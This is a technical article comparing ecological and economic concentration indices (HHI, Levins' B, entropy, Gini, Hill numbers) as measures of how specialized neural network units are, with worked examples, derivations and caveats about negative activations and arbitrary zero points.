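# Niche breadth and concentration indices as measures of specialization in neural network units

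## What the indices are and the table they are computed from

Niche breadth indices and concentration indices are formulas that take the proportions of a total that fall into different categories and reduce them to a single number. Ecologists use niche breadth to measure how many kinds of food or habitat a species uses. Economists use concentration to measure how much a few firms dominate a market or a few regions dominate an industry. Many of the formulas are the same in both fields. Researchers who study the inside of neural networks also use them, usually under other names, to measure how specialized one part of a network is.

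A *unit* is whatever part of the network a researcher scores, such as a single neuron, a feature of a sparse autoencoder, or an expert in a mixture-of-experts model. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites the activity inside a model as a much longer list of features, only a small fraction of which are active at once. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) uses autoencoders with ten thousand to a hundred thousand features, of which hundreds are active at once. An expert is one of many subnetworks in its model, and a router sends each piece of text to only a few of them. For every input, a neuron or feature produces a number, its *activation*. For an expert, the nearest equivalent is how often or how heavily the router uses it. The researcher also has to sort the inputs into *categories*, such as image classes, topics, languages or clusters of similar text.

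### The unit-by-category table

The measurements then fit into a *unit-by-category table*, with a row for each unit and a column for each category. Each cell holds a number for how much that unit responds to that category. In this small invented example the cells are average activations:

| | French | Code | Law | Recipes | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Unit B | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
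| Unit C | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Unit D | 7 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 34 |
| Column total | 28 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 58 |

Ecologists have used this layout for more than half a century. Colwell and Futuyma (1971), in *On the Measurement of Niche Breadth and Overlap*, call it the resource matrix. Its rows are species, its columns are "resource states" such as food types or patches of habitat, and each cell counts the individuals of one species in one state. Economists use tables of industries and regions or countries. Aiginger and Davies (2004), in *Industrial Specialisation and Geographic Concentration*, used the value added of 99 manufacturing industries in 14 European countries, with the countries as columns, so their table is transposed relative to the ecologists' table. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) gives an example from a language model,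 where the rows are autoencoder features, the columns are languages, and each cell is the probability that the feature is active on text in that language.

### From a row to a number

A *share* is a cell divided by a total. Dividing unit A's row by its total of 10 gives shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. In the formulas below, p is a share and k is the number of categories, which is 4 for unit A. The last two columns show each index's value when a unit uses all four categories equally and when it uses only one.

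| Index | Formula | Unit A | Equal use | One category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest share | max p | 0.70 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) | Σ p² | 0.52 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Levins' B | 1 / Σ p² | 1.92 | 4 | 1 |
| Shannon entropy (nats) | −Σ p ln p | 0.94 | 1.39 | 0 |
| Gini coefficient | Σ Σ \|pᵢ − pⱼ\| / 2k | 0.45 | 0 | 0.75 |

The HHI is the sum of the squared shares: 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.52. This is also the probability that two randomly chosen portions of the unit's total response came from the same category. US antitrust officials use percentages instead of fractions, so they would write it as 5,200.

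Levins' B is the reciprocal of the HHI and is easier to picture. A unit that split its response evenly between two categories would score exactly 2, so unit A, at 1.92, counts as slightly narrower, even though the two units' rows would look very different. Economists call this quantity the "numbers equivalent". *Effective sample size approximations as entropy measures* (2026), which matches such formulas across fields, points out that it is also one version of the effective sample size used in statistics.

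Shannon entropy, which comes from information theory, is the sum of each share multiplied by its own logarithm, with the sign reversed. Unit A's large share contributes 0.25 and each small share 0.23, for a total of 0.94 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. The three small shares supply nearly three-quarters of the entropy but only 6% of the HHI, and this accounts for most of the practical difference between the two indices. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives 2.56, another equivalent number of categories. Both this figure and Levins' B are Hill numbers, a family of such equivalents that differ in how much weight they give to large shares.

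The Gini coefficient measures inequality among the shares. In unit A, three of the six pairs of shares differ by 0.6 and the other three are equal. Summing the differences with each pair counted in both orders gives 3.6, and dividing by 2k, which is 8, gives 0.45. This version has a maximum of (k − 1)/k, which is 0.75 for four categories. Another version divides by that maximum so that the highest possible value is always 1, which gives unit A 0.60. Two studies could therefore report 0.45 and 0.60 for identical rows.

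The largest share, the HHI and the Gini coefficient rise as a unit becomes more specialized, while Levins' B and the entropy fall. All five are absolute indices, for which an unspecialized unit is one that uses every category equally, whereas for relative indices it is one that uses each category in proportion to how common that category is.

In a worked example, the textbook chapter *Niche Measures and Resource Preferences* (2021) lists the diets of two desert lizards across 19 kinds of food. The whiptail lizard eats all 19, but termites, insect larvae and beetles make up 65% of its diet, and its Levins' B is only 5.8. The side-blotched lizard eats all of them except scorpions, and the same calculation gives it a B of 7.3. The whiptail is therefore more specialized by Levins' B, even though it eats one more kind of food.

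### Where the formulas came from

Several people arrived at the sum of squared shares independently, which is one reason it has so many names. The oldest source is *Variabilità e Mutabilità*, a book the Italian statistician Corrado Gini published in 1912. Ceriani and Verme (2012), in *The origins of the Gini index*, find thirteen formulations of the inequality coefficient in the book's first part, which deals with quantities such as income. Pellegrino (2024), in *The Gini coefficient*, dates the coefficient differently, saying that Gini proposed the average difference between pairs in 1912 and a concentration ratio with a maximum of 1 in 1914, and that Gaetano Pietra derived the version in common use today, whose maximum is below 1, in 1915.

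The second part of Gini's book covers qualitative categories, a subject on which Ceriani (2024), in *Gini on mutability*, judges it to be almost 40 years ahead of the literature. It contains what economists now call the Gini-Simpson index, which equals 1 minus the HHI (Bossert, D'Ambrosio and Weber, 2020, *Distance-based social index numbers*). Two different indices therefore carry Gini's name. The Gini coefficient rises with concentration, while the Gini-Simpson index falls. For unit A the coefficient is 0.45 and the Gini-Simpson index is 0.48, so it would be easy to miss that one had been mistaken for the other.

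*The Surprising Hybrid Pedigree of Measures of Diversity and Economic Concentration* (Adajar, Berndt and Conti, 2019) traces the index's history in economics. Albert Hirschman introduced the index, in square-root form, in a 1945 book on foreign trade. Orris Herfindahl, unaware of this, devised it again for a 1950 dissertation on the American steel industry. Gideon Rosenbluth's *Measures of Concentration* (1955) credited Herfindahl, and the index became known by his name. In 1964 Hirschman complained in print that it was named after either Gini, who had not invented it, or Herfindahl, who had reinvented it.

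The formula had meanwhile appeared in biology, in Simpson's (1949) one-page *Nature* note, *Measurement of Diversity*. Simpson defined the sum of squared proportions as a measure of concentration and interpreted it as the probability that two individuals drawn at random belong to the same group. In *Evolution in Changing Environments*, the ecologist Richard Levins (1968) suggested both the inverse of Simpson's sum and the Shannon entropy as measures of niche breadth, and Colwell and Futuyma (1971) took up both.

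### Rows and columns answer different questions

All the calculations so far use a single row of the table. They measure *specialization*, which is how few categories one unit responds to. *Localization* is how few units respond to one category. We measure it by dividing each cell in a column by the column total and applying the same formulas.

In the invented table, row and column HHIs differ about as much as they can. Units B and C respond only to French, so each has a row HHI of 1. But all four units contribute equally to the French response, so the column HHI for French is 0.25, the lowest possible with four units. Unit D responds almost equally to every category and has a row HHI of 0.25, yet it supplies nine-tenths of the response to each of code, law and recipes, so those columns each have an HHI of 0.82. Rows show what a unit responds to, while columns show which units respond to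 a category. Someone looking for the units that respond to code therefore needs the column, because a list of the most specialized units would be topped by B and C, which do not respond to code at all.

One might still expect the two to move together on average. Aiginger and Davies worked out when they do. Translated into units and categories, their identity is:

average row entropy = average column entropy − entropy of the row totals + entropy of the column totals

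Each average weights a row or column by its total. For the table above, the equation is 0.97 = 0.84 − 1.13 + 1.26. If the distributions of row totals and column totals stay fixed, any change in average specialization comes with an equal change in average localization. If those distributions shift, the two averages can move in opposite directions, as they did in European manufacturing between 1985 and 1998. The typical country became more specialized, with its output going from the equivalent of 58.6 equal-sized industries to 55.2. The typical industry became less concentrated geographically, going from the equivalent of 7.15 equal-sized countries to 7.32. The distributions had shifted because smaller countries grew faster than larger ones and larger industries grew faster than smaller ones.

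Comparing two layers of a network, or one model before and after further training, is the same sort of comparison, and there is little reason to expect the totals to match. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* deals with features that are active on more than 10% of all tokens (the word fragments a language model reads), in a setting where most features are rarely active. A finding that units have become more specialized is therefore not evidence that categories have become more localized. The identity is also specific to entropy, which Aiginger and Davies chose because the HHI and the Gini coefficient do not add up in this way.

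### Why interpretability researchers want a number

A *monosemantic* unit responds to one concept, and a *polysemantic* unit responds to several unrelated ones. The distinction matters to interpretability, the study of how networks carry out their computations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists greater assurance about the behaviour of AI systems among the field's possible benefits. If a unit has a single meaning, a person can label it and then monitor or alter it with some idea of what will follow. A label that covers only one of a unit's several meanings is a poor guide to what the unit's activity means or what altering it will do.

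With a handful of units, a researcher can judge how specialized each one is by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Judging a hundred thousand units, or comparing two training methods, requires a numerical measure. *Language Defaults Before Content* describes the hypothesis motivating sparse autoencoders as the idea that their features are more nearly monosemantic than neurons. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, find that neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, so the neuron remains a serious candidate for the unit of analysis. Sparsity and monosemanticity are different properties, but comparing neurons and autoencoder features on either property requires a measure that applies to both kinds of unit.

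Some of the measures in use are plainly rows of the table put through one of the formulas above:

- *Conceptual Content in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) takes a Gini index along each neuron's row of responses to image classes, and reads a low value as a sign of a "multi-faceted" neuron.
- *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) uses the largest share, leaving negative activations out of the total, and generally calls a neuron monosemantic above 0.999. Unit A, at 0.7, is nowhere near.
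- *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) scores a specialized neuron by the share of its activation energy that comes from its own cluster of inputs. With 50 clusters, equal use gives 0.02.

Other measures do not use categories. *Learning from Emergence* (2023) aimed to detect monosemantic neurons in order to inhibit them, and named the lack of a measurement as an obstacle. Earlier methods first had to match neurons to features in a hand-made dataset. The paper's metric measures how far a neuron's activation departs from its average, on the reasoning that a monosemantic neuron is usually inactive and occasionally very active. This metric needs no table, but it does not identify which concept the neuron responds to.

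A polysemantic unit is defined as responding to *unrelated* concepts, but none of the five formulas has a term for how related two categories are. A unit that responds equally to French and Spanish gets the same score as one that responds equally to French and recipes. Colwell and Futuyma described the ecological form of this problem in 1971, and illustrated it with a well-known piece of false reasoning. If every sort of eucalyptus leaf counts as a separate food and all garbage counts as one, the koala comes out as a generalist and the Virginia opossum as a specialist.

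Four searches of the preprint server arXiv and one of the wider web found no study that applies niche breadth, under that name, to neurons, features or experts. The searches did not cover PubMed, so they could have missed a study in a biomedical journal. Two papers come close. *Emergent Specialization in Learner Populations* (2026) gives each competing agent a "niche affinity" across environmental conditions and scores it as 1 minus the ratio of the entropy to its maximum, which would be 0.32 for unit A's shares. But it scores whole agents, not parts of a network. *Relationship between Diversity and Perfomance of Multiple Classifiers for Decision Support* (2008) applies Simpson's index, which it credits to ecology, to an ensemble in which each "species" is a set of networks with the same structure.

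## Mathematical comparison: which indices agree and which can reverse a ranking

The ecologist Mark Hill introduced the Hill numbers, the family that includes Levins' B and the exponential of the entropy, in 1973 as measures of diversity. All of them come from one formula and differ only in a setting called the order, q:

Hill number of order q = (Σ p^q)^(1/(1 − q))

The sum covers only the categories with a share above zero.

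### Four indices from one formula

At order 0 every term in the sum equals 1, so the result is the number of categories the unit responds to at all. At order 2 the sum is the HHI and the exponent is −1, which gives Levins' B. The formula is undefined at order 1 because the exponent 1/(1 − q) divides by zero. But as q approaches 1, the sum is approximately 1 + (1 − q) × entropy, so the result approaches e to the power of the entropy. As q grows without limit, the term for the largest share dominates the sum and the result approaches 1 divided by the largest share.

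| Order q | Index | Unit A | Average of the rarities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Number of categories used | 4 | Arithmetic mean |
| 1 | Exponential of Shannon entropy | 2.56 | Geometric mean |
| 2 | Levins' B | 1.92 | Harmonic mean |
| ∞ | 1 / largest share | 1.43 | Smallest value |

The last column follows Leinster's *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), which calls 1/p the rarity of a category, so a category with a tenth of the response has a rarity of 10. Every Hill number is an average of the rarities, weighted by the shares, and its order determines the kind of average. Unit A's rarities are 1.43 for French and 10 for each of the other three categories. The 10s pull the arithmetic mean up to 4, while the harmonic mean stays close to 1.43.

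If a unit's non-zero shares are all equal, its Hill number is the same at every order q. For any other unit, the Hill number falls as q rises, and a steep fall means most of the categories have small shares. Leinster gives the example of the great apes, which have eight living species. Because 99.99% of the individuals are human, the Hill number is 8 at order 0 but barely above 1 at order 2. Order 0 is of little use for neurons because it counts a share of 0.0001 as much as a share of 0.5, and a unit with any background activity responds at least slightly to every category.

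### Levins' B under other names

Neuroscientists have their own measure of how selectively a neuron responds, Treves-Rolls sparseness. *The Role of Architectural and Learning Constraints in Neural Network Models* applies it to the hidden neurons of artificial networks. For responses r to k stimuli, it is the square of the mean response divided by the mean of the squared responses:

(Σ r / k)² / (Σ r² / k) = (Σ r)² / (k Σ r²)

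Since each share is r divided by Σ r, the HHI is Σ r² / (Σ r)². The expression on the right is therefore 1/(k × HHI), or B/k. Unit A scores 1.92/4 = 0.48. Selective neurons score low, and a neuron that responds to a single stimulus has the lowest possible score, 1/k.

Vinje and Gallant's rescaled version is 0 when all responses are equal and 1 when only one is nonzero. In terms of Levins' B it is (k − B)/(k − 1), which is 0.69 for unit A. *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* uses the formula to compute both "lifetime sparseness", over one unit's responses to all stimuli (a row of the unit-by-category table), and "population sparseness", over all units' responses to one stimulus (a column). In the previous section's invented table, population sparseness is 0 for the French column and 0.93 for the code column.

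The participation ratio, which researchers use to estimate how many dimensions a network's activity occupies, is also Levins' B, with different inputs. The inputs are the eigenvalues of the activity's covariance matrix, which measure how much the activity varies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The participation ratio is the square of the eigenvalues' sum divided by the sum of their squares. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) writes it as 1/Σ p², where each p is an eigenvalue's share of the total, and compares it with the "effective rank", which is the exponential of the entropy of the same shares. The participation ratio can never exceed the effective rank, because the two are Hill numbers of orders 2 and 1. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) computes both on numerical representations of text and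 warns that they can differ considerably when there are many small eigenvalues. A participation ratio of 5 means that a whole population of units has five directions of variation, not that any unit responds to five categories.

### The class selectivity index depends on the number of classes

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) adapted a different measure from neuroscience for image networks in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*. Their class selectivity index is the difference between a unit's mean response to its top class and its mean response to all other classes, divided by the sum of those two means. The index depends only on the number of classes k and the largest share p, which links it to the Hill numbers.

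To see this, let M be the sum of the unit's mean responses to the k classes, and suppose the classes contain equal numbers of images. The top class has a mean response of pM. The remaining (1 − p)M belongs to k − 1 classes, so their average is (1 − p)M/(k − 1). Substituting these into the definition cancels M, and multiplying the top and bottom by k − 1 gives:

selectivity = (p(k − 1) − (1 − p)) / (p(k − 1) + (1 − p)) = (kp − 1) / ((k − 2)p + 1)

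For unit A this is (2.8 − 1)/(1.4 + 1) = 0.75, the same as (7 − 1)/(7 + 1) from the raw activations.

The index compares the top class with the average of the other classes, so units with the same score can have very different shares of their response in the top class. With 1,000 classes, a unit whose top class holds just 1% of the summed class means scores 9/10.98, or 0.82, even though the other 999 classes together supply 99% of the response. With 10 classes, the top class would need 53% of the total to reach the same score. In both cases, the top class's mean is about ten times the average of the others. A unit with 10 classes whose top class holds 10% scores 0, because 10% is the share each class would have if the unit responded equally to all of them.

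A score of 0.82 also does not determine how a unit's responses are distributed over the other classes. If the largest class has 1% of the total response and the other 999 classes share the remaining 99% equally, Levins' B is 925. If the unit instead responds equally to only 100 of the 1,000 classes, its largest share and selectivity are still 1% and 0.82, but its Levins' B is 100. A high class selectivity index therefore does not show that a unit responds to few classes.

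The derivation assumes that no class mean is negative. If the highest class mean were 1 and the other class means averaged −0.5, the index would be 3, outside its intended range of 0 to 1. Morcos and colleagues met this assumption by scoring networks that replace negative activations with zero in every layer but the last. They also acknowledged that a unit with a little information about every class would get a low score, and they repeated their analyses using mutual information, which can be high for such a unit.

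### What a measure of breadth should do

One way to choose between indices is to write down how a good one should behave and check which ones comply. Ahern, Kong and Yan (2024), in *The Anatomy of Concentration*, set out four axioms that economists and ecologists proposed independently. In terms of units and categories, they are:

- **Evenness:** a unit is at its broadest when all its shares are equal.
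- **Transfers:** moving some response from a stronger category to a weaker one makes the unit broader.
- **Entry:** a response to an additional category makes the unit broader.
- **Replication:** if a unit's row is repeated on a second, separate set of categories, its breadth doubles.

| Index | Evenness | Transfers | Entry | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of categories (q = 0) | Tied | No | Yes | Yes |
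| Exponential of entropy (q = 1) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Levins' B (q = 2) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 1 / largest share (q = ∞) | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Shannon entropy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| HHI | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Treves-Rolls sparseness | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Gini coefficient | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Class selectivity index | Yes | Partly | No | No |

"Tied" means that equal shares reach the maximum, as does every other row without zeros. "Partly" means that only transfers to or from the top category can change the score. Moving response among the other categories leaves the largest share unchanged.

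Ahern and colleagues state that every Hill number with an order above 0 satisfies all four axioms. This claim is too strong for the entry axiom. If unit A had an average activation of 70 on a fifth category, that category would dominate the row, and Levins' B would fall from 1.92 to 1.29. The economists Leslie Hannah and J. A. Kay avoided this problem in their 1977 list of seven criteria by limiting the entry condition to new firms smaller than the average existing one. The "yes" entries in the table should be read with the same restriction. Latreille and Mackley turn the seven criteria into a teaching exercise in *Using Excel to Illustrate Hannah and Kay's Concentration Axioms*.

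A score that satisfies replication is proportional to breadth. A unit that responds equally to 100 categories has an entropy of 4.61, and one that responds equally to 200 has an entropy of 5.30. The second unit is twice as broad, but its entropy is only 15% higher. Taking the exponential recovers 100 and 200. The HHI also fails replication, since it halves when breadth doubles, and taking its reciprocal corrects this.

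The replication axiom is also restrictive. *Measuring Diversity in Heterogeneous Information Networks* (2020) states a theorem that only the Hill numbers satisfy it within a much wider family of averages. Leinster proves a related result from different axioms, and *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) uses that result to bring Hill numbers into machine learning. That paper also points out that Hill numbers ignore similarity altogether, so changing the order does not help when categories are related.

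### Why the Gini coefficient measures something else

Suppose we add a fifth category, poetry, and unit A responds to it weakly, with an average activation of 0.5. The unit is now slightly less specialized in the ordinary sense. Levins' B rises from 1.92 to 2.11 and the exponential of the entropy from 2.56 to 2.97, both indicating a broader unit. But the Gini coefficient rises from 0.45 to 0.50, the class selectivity index rises from 0.75 to 0.78, and Treves-Rolls sparseness falls from 0.48 to 0.42, all of which indicate a *narrower* unit. They move this way because adding a weak category makes the activations more unequal.

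The Gini coefficient measures inequality among the listed categories, so lists of different lengths can give the same value. A unit that responds equally to every category scores 0, whether there are two or a hundred. If a unit responds equally to m of k categories and not at all to the rest, its Gini coefficient is 1 − m/k. Five categories out of 10 give 0.5 and five out of 1,000 give 0.995, although Levins' B is 5 in both cases. Ahern and colleagues note that Hirschman identified entry as the axiom that separates measures of concentration from measures of inequality.

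The HHI combines inequality and number in a way that is easy to write out:

HHI = (1 + variance of the responses / squared mean response) / k

For unit A the variance is 6.75 and the squared mean is 6.25, so the HHI is (1 + 6.75/6.25)/4 = 2.08/4 = 0.52. The numerator depends on inequality and the denominator is the number of categories. Similarly, at order 1, entropy equals ln k minus the Theil index, another measure of inequality. *On Measures of Dissimilarity on the Majorization Simplex* (2026) cites an earlier proposal that extends this index to orders above 1. Bajo Rubio and Salas (1999) showed that for all concentration indices built on Hill numbers, any change in concentration splits exactly into a change in inequality and a change in the number of firms. The inequality measures that fit this split are the generalized entropy indices, which do not include the Gini coefficient.

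There is nevertheless a well-known argument for the Gini coefficient. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, tested fifteen measures against six criteria, four of them taken from the economics of income inequality. They were interested in signals, where a representation is sparse when a few coefficients hold most of the energy. They concluded that only the Gini coefficient met all six criteria.

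| Criterion | Required effect on sparsity | HHI | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | Falls when a large value gives to a smaller one | Yes | Yes |
| Scaling | Unchanged when all values are multiplied by a constant | Yes | Yes |
| Rising Tide | Falls when all values gain the same amount | Yes | Yes |
| Cloning | Unchanged when the whole list is duplicated | No | Yes |
| Bill Gates | Rises when one value becomes extremely large | Yes | Yes |
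| Babies | Rises when a zero is added | No | Yes |

The HHI column differs from Hurley and Rickard's table only on Rising Tide. They tested the square root of the HHI, which ranks rows identically, and wrongly concluded that it fails this criterion. In their own test case, which adds 0.5 to the values 1, 3 and 5, the HHI falls from 0.43 to 0.41, as the criterion requires. They also report that the Hoyer measure passes, although for a fixed number of values it is only a rescaling of the same square root. In their table, Shannon entropy passes no criteria, but they computed it from squared values and gave it a sign that makes it rise with evenness, so the result does not apply to the entropy of shares. With its sign reversed, the entropy of shares passes and fails the same criteria as the HHI.

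The two criteria that the HHI fails, cloning and Babies, are incompatible with what a count of categories should do. Cloning requires the score to stay the same when the row is duplicated, but replication requires breadth to double. Babies requires a unit's specialization score to rise when the researcher adds a category that the unit does not respond to, which leaves a Hill number unchanged. Hurley and Rickard prove that Babies follows from Robin Hood, scaling and cloning together. Anyone who accepts cloning and the other two requirements, which are fairly uncontroversial, must therefore accept a score that depends on how many irrelevant categories are on the list.

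Cloning is still a reasonable criterion for some purposes. Hurley and Rickard justify it by arguing that a measure should settle down as more values are drawn from the same distribution. If the columns are individual stimuli sampled from a large pool, Levins' B keeps growing as the neuron is shown more of them. Dividing by k stops the growth and gives Treves-Rolls sparseness, which estimates the fraction of the pool that the neuron responds to. But if the columns are a fixed set of languages or topics, and the researcher wants to know how many of them a unit responds to, a fraction is not the quantity they need. *On Rank Graduation Metrics for High Dimensional Ordinal Data* (2025) describes another family of measures that, like the Gini coefficient, meets all six criteria.

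### When the indices must agree, and when they can disagree

Within a single study, every unit usually has the same number of categories, which removes much of the disagreement between indices. A simple test for any remaining disagreement is to compare the running totals of two units' shares, sorted from largest to smallest. Unit A's totals are 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 1, and unit D's are 0.26, 0.53, 0.79 and 1. Unit A is ahead or level at every step, so its row *majorizes* unit D's. This means that no Hill number can rank unit A as the broader of the two, nor can the Gini coefficient or the class selectivity index.

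*Geometry of Rényi Entropy on the Majorization Lattice* (2026) describes the test graphically. Plotting the running totals gives a Lorenz curve, and one row majorizes another when its curve never drops below the other's. The first of Hannah and Kay's criteria uses the same idea. Economics Network's *Industry Concentration & the Hannah-Kay Axioms* adds that if the curves cross, the ranking depends on the weight given to large and small firms.

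Consider two more invented units, scored on the same 51 categories. Unit E has half its response in one category and 1% in each of the 50 others. Unit F divides its response equally among five categories and ignores the remaining 46. After two categories unit E is ahead, 0.51 to 0.40, but after three it is behind, 0.52 to 0.60. The curves cross, and the indices disagree:

| Index | Unit E | Unit F | Narrower unit |
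|---|---|---|---|
| Number of categories (q = 0) | 51 | 5 | F |
| Exponential of entropy (q = 1) | 14.1 | 5 | F |
| Levins' B (q = 2) | 3.9 | 5 | E |
| 1 / largest share (q = ∞) | 2 | 5 | E |
| Gini coefficient | 0.48 | 0.90 | F |
| Class selectivity index | 0.96 | 0.85 | E |

The ranking of the two units by Hill number reverses at an order of about 1.68, though this value would be different for another pair of units. The two groups of indices disagree because they weight the 50 small shares differently. These shares make up half of unit E's response but contribute only 2% of its HHI. Higher orders suit someone who wants to label each unit with its top category, since that label would cover half of unit E's response and only a fifth of unit F's. Lower orders suit someone who needs to know everything that might activate a unit, because they give more weight to unit E's small shares. But if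 those shares are only background activity, unit E responds to just one category, and the lower orders are misleading.

Crossings are common in ecological data. Leinster compared pairs of sites using published figures for marine organisms at 16 sites on the Norwegian continental shelf. In at least 53 of the 120 pairs, which site was more diverse depended on the order of the diversity measure. The true number could be higher, because the figures covered only orders 0, 1 and 2.

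Leinster warns that having so many measures lets a scientist choose, consciously or not, the one that supports the desired conclusion. He recommends plotting the Hill number against q, which ecologists call a diversity profile. If one unit's profile lies below another's throughout, the first unit is narrower at every order. If the profiles cross, the plot shows where. A profile determines the shares in a row but not which category has which share. Inspecting a profile for each of a hundred thousand features would be impractical, but reporting orders 1 and 2 side by side would reveal many of the reversals.

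### US employment: more concentrated or less?

Ahern and colleagues found a reversal in whether American industries were becoming more concentrated. Several studies had reported that they were, and regulators had cited the trend in calling for stronger enforcement of competition law. Ahern and colleagues calculated each firm's share of employment in its industry from 1990 to 2020, excluding firms with fewer than 20 employees, and averaged across industries.

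At order 2, the average industry went from the equivalent of 46.8 equal-sized firms to 28.0, a fall of 40%. This matches the earlier studies, which used the HHI. At order 1, it rose 6.7%, from 649.9 to 693.2. The actual number of firms rose from 941.4 to 1,106.2. Industries had gained firms while their employment had become more uneven, and the order determined which change had more effect on the result. The order-2 figure fell over each decade, while the order-1 figure dipped slightly by 2000, peaked around 2012 and then partly fell back. Together, these results suggest that concentration rose among the largest firms and changed little overall.

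A neural network could produce the same pattern. If training strengthened each unit's response to its top category while adding weak responses to many others, the average unit would become more specialized by Levins' B and less specialized by entropy. A paper that reported only one of these indices would give readers the wrong impression, even though its results were accurate.

Ahern and colleagues argue that order 1 is the better default. They call it "balanced" because it weights each firm in proportion to its share, and they regard the HHI's squaring as an arbitrary choice that Hirschman and Herfindahl made partly for ease of calculation. Order 2 is substantially more sensitive to growth in the largest share. If one of eight equal firms grows while the other seven shrink equally, its share has to double to bring the effective number down to 7 at order 2, but has to grow by 159% at order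 1. This difference does not show which order is right for a neuron, because that depends on how much the neuron's weak responses matter to the person studying it.

Their other argument is statistical. A few firms are vastly larger than the rest, and a small sample will often miss them. Ahern and colleagues drew 10,000 random samples for each of several sample sizes and distributions and compared the average Hill number with its theoretical value. For 100 firms from a moderately skewed lognormal distribution, the average was 1.8% too high at order 1 and 13.3% too high at order 2. For 25 firms from a Pareto distribution, which has a heavier tail, the errors were 3.7% and 39.6%. For 100 firms from a very skewed lognormal distribution, they were 35.9% and 265%. In the most extreme Pareto distributions, the theoretical value at order 2 does not exist because the variance of firm size is infinite.

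These results favour order 1 when the *categories* are sampled. In the simulations, every draw is a new firm whose size is known exactly. The closest equivalent for a neural network would be to draw a few dozen concepts at random from the thousands a model might represent and measure a unit's response to each without error. Most studies of units instead fix the categories in advance and estimate each response from a limited number of inputs, so the errors are in the cells of the table. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count individuals and overlook rare species. Ahern and colleagues say in a footnote that this distorts the indices more at *lower* orders.

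## Turning activations into shares and choosing a baseline

An ecologist who counts 70 bee visits to clover and 30 to thistles can say that clover received 70% of them. This works because counts are never negative and each visit belongs to exactly one plant, so the parts add up to the whole. An economist's counts of workers have the same two properties. EcoSim's *Niche Overlap*, a help page for ecology software, lists counts, biomasses, activity times and percentages as valid entries, but no negative numbers.

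For an expert in a mixture-of-experts model, each cell can be the number of tokens the router sends to that expert, and the resulting shares are as valid as those for the bees. Activations are harder to convert into shares.

### Negative activations

Some neurons output zero instead of a negative number, so negative values are not a problem in their rows. But many recent language models use gated neurons, whose activations can be negative. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) describes a gated neuron's activation as the product of two numbers. The first is the gate after it passes through a function called Swish, which leaves large positive values almost unchanged and turns negative values into small negative ones. The second is the linear input, which can have any size and either sign. If the gate is strongly positive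 and the linear input is strongly negative, the activation is strongly negative.

Suppose unit G has average activations of 7 for French, 1 for code, −3 for law and −3 for recipes. Dividing each by the total of 2 gives shares of 3.5, 0.5, −1.5 and −1.5. These sum to 1, but their squares sum to 17, so Levins' B is 1/17, or about 0.06. This value is meaningless, because B is the effective number of categories a unit responds to and should be at least 1. If the French average were 5, the total would be zero and the shares would be undefined.

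Averaging can also hide a response altogether. If a unit's activation is 10 on half of the French texts and −10 on the other half, its French average is 0, the same as for a unit that never reacts to French.

### The zero point is arbitrary

Even a row with no negative cells has a problem. Multiplying all of unit A's averages by 10 changes nothing, because the factor cancels when we divide by the total. Adding 5 to each of them changes every index:

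| Index | Unit A (7, 1, 1, 1) | Multiplied by 10 | With 5 added (12, 6, 6, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest share | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| HHI | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Levins' B | 1.92 | 1.92 | 3.57 |
| Exponential of entropy | 2.56 | 2.56 | 3.79 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| Class selectivity index | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.33 |

The addition leaves the variance of the responses at 6.75 but triples their mean, from 2.5 to 7.5. The HHI depends on the ratio of the variance to the squared mean, so it falls, as the "Rising Tide" criterion from the previous section requires. Hurley and Rickard justify this criterion with the example that if everyone receives a trillion dollars, the existing differences in wealth become negligible. But a constant can be added to activations without changing anything the network does.

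The reason is that the next layer multiplies the activations by weights and adds a constant, called a bias. *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* (2021) gives the algebra. If x is the list of activations, W the next layer's weights and b its biases, then

W(γx + δ**1**) + b = (γW)x + (b + δW**1**)

where **1** is a list of ones. The left side is a network whose activations have been rescaled by γ and shifted by δ. The right side is a network with the original activations and different weights and biases. Both pass the same numbers on, so a unit with a Levins' B of 1.92 in one network can have a B of 3.57 in the other.

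Engineers shift and rescale activations in practice. *Outlier Suppression+* (2023) describes a method for storing language models at lower numerical precision. It subtracts a separate constant from each channel of a layer's output, divides by a separate scale, and adjusts the following weights and biases so that the model's output stays the same. Since each channel gets its own constant, the shift could change which of two units looks more specialized.

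A network's design can also set the zero point. In experiments for *Rethinking Activation Functions* (2026), networks subtract a layer's current average activation from each neuron's activation. On every input, some neurons in the layer must then have negative values, unless all are equally active.

For some units, zero is a meaningful baseline. A sparse-autoencoder feature contributes nothing to the reconstruction when its activation is zero, so one could shift its baseline but would have little reason to.

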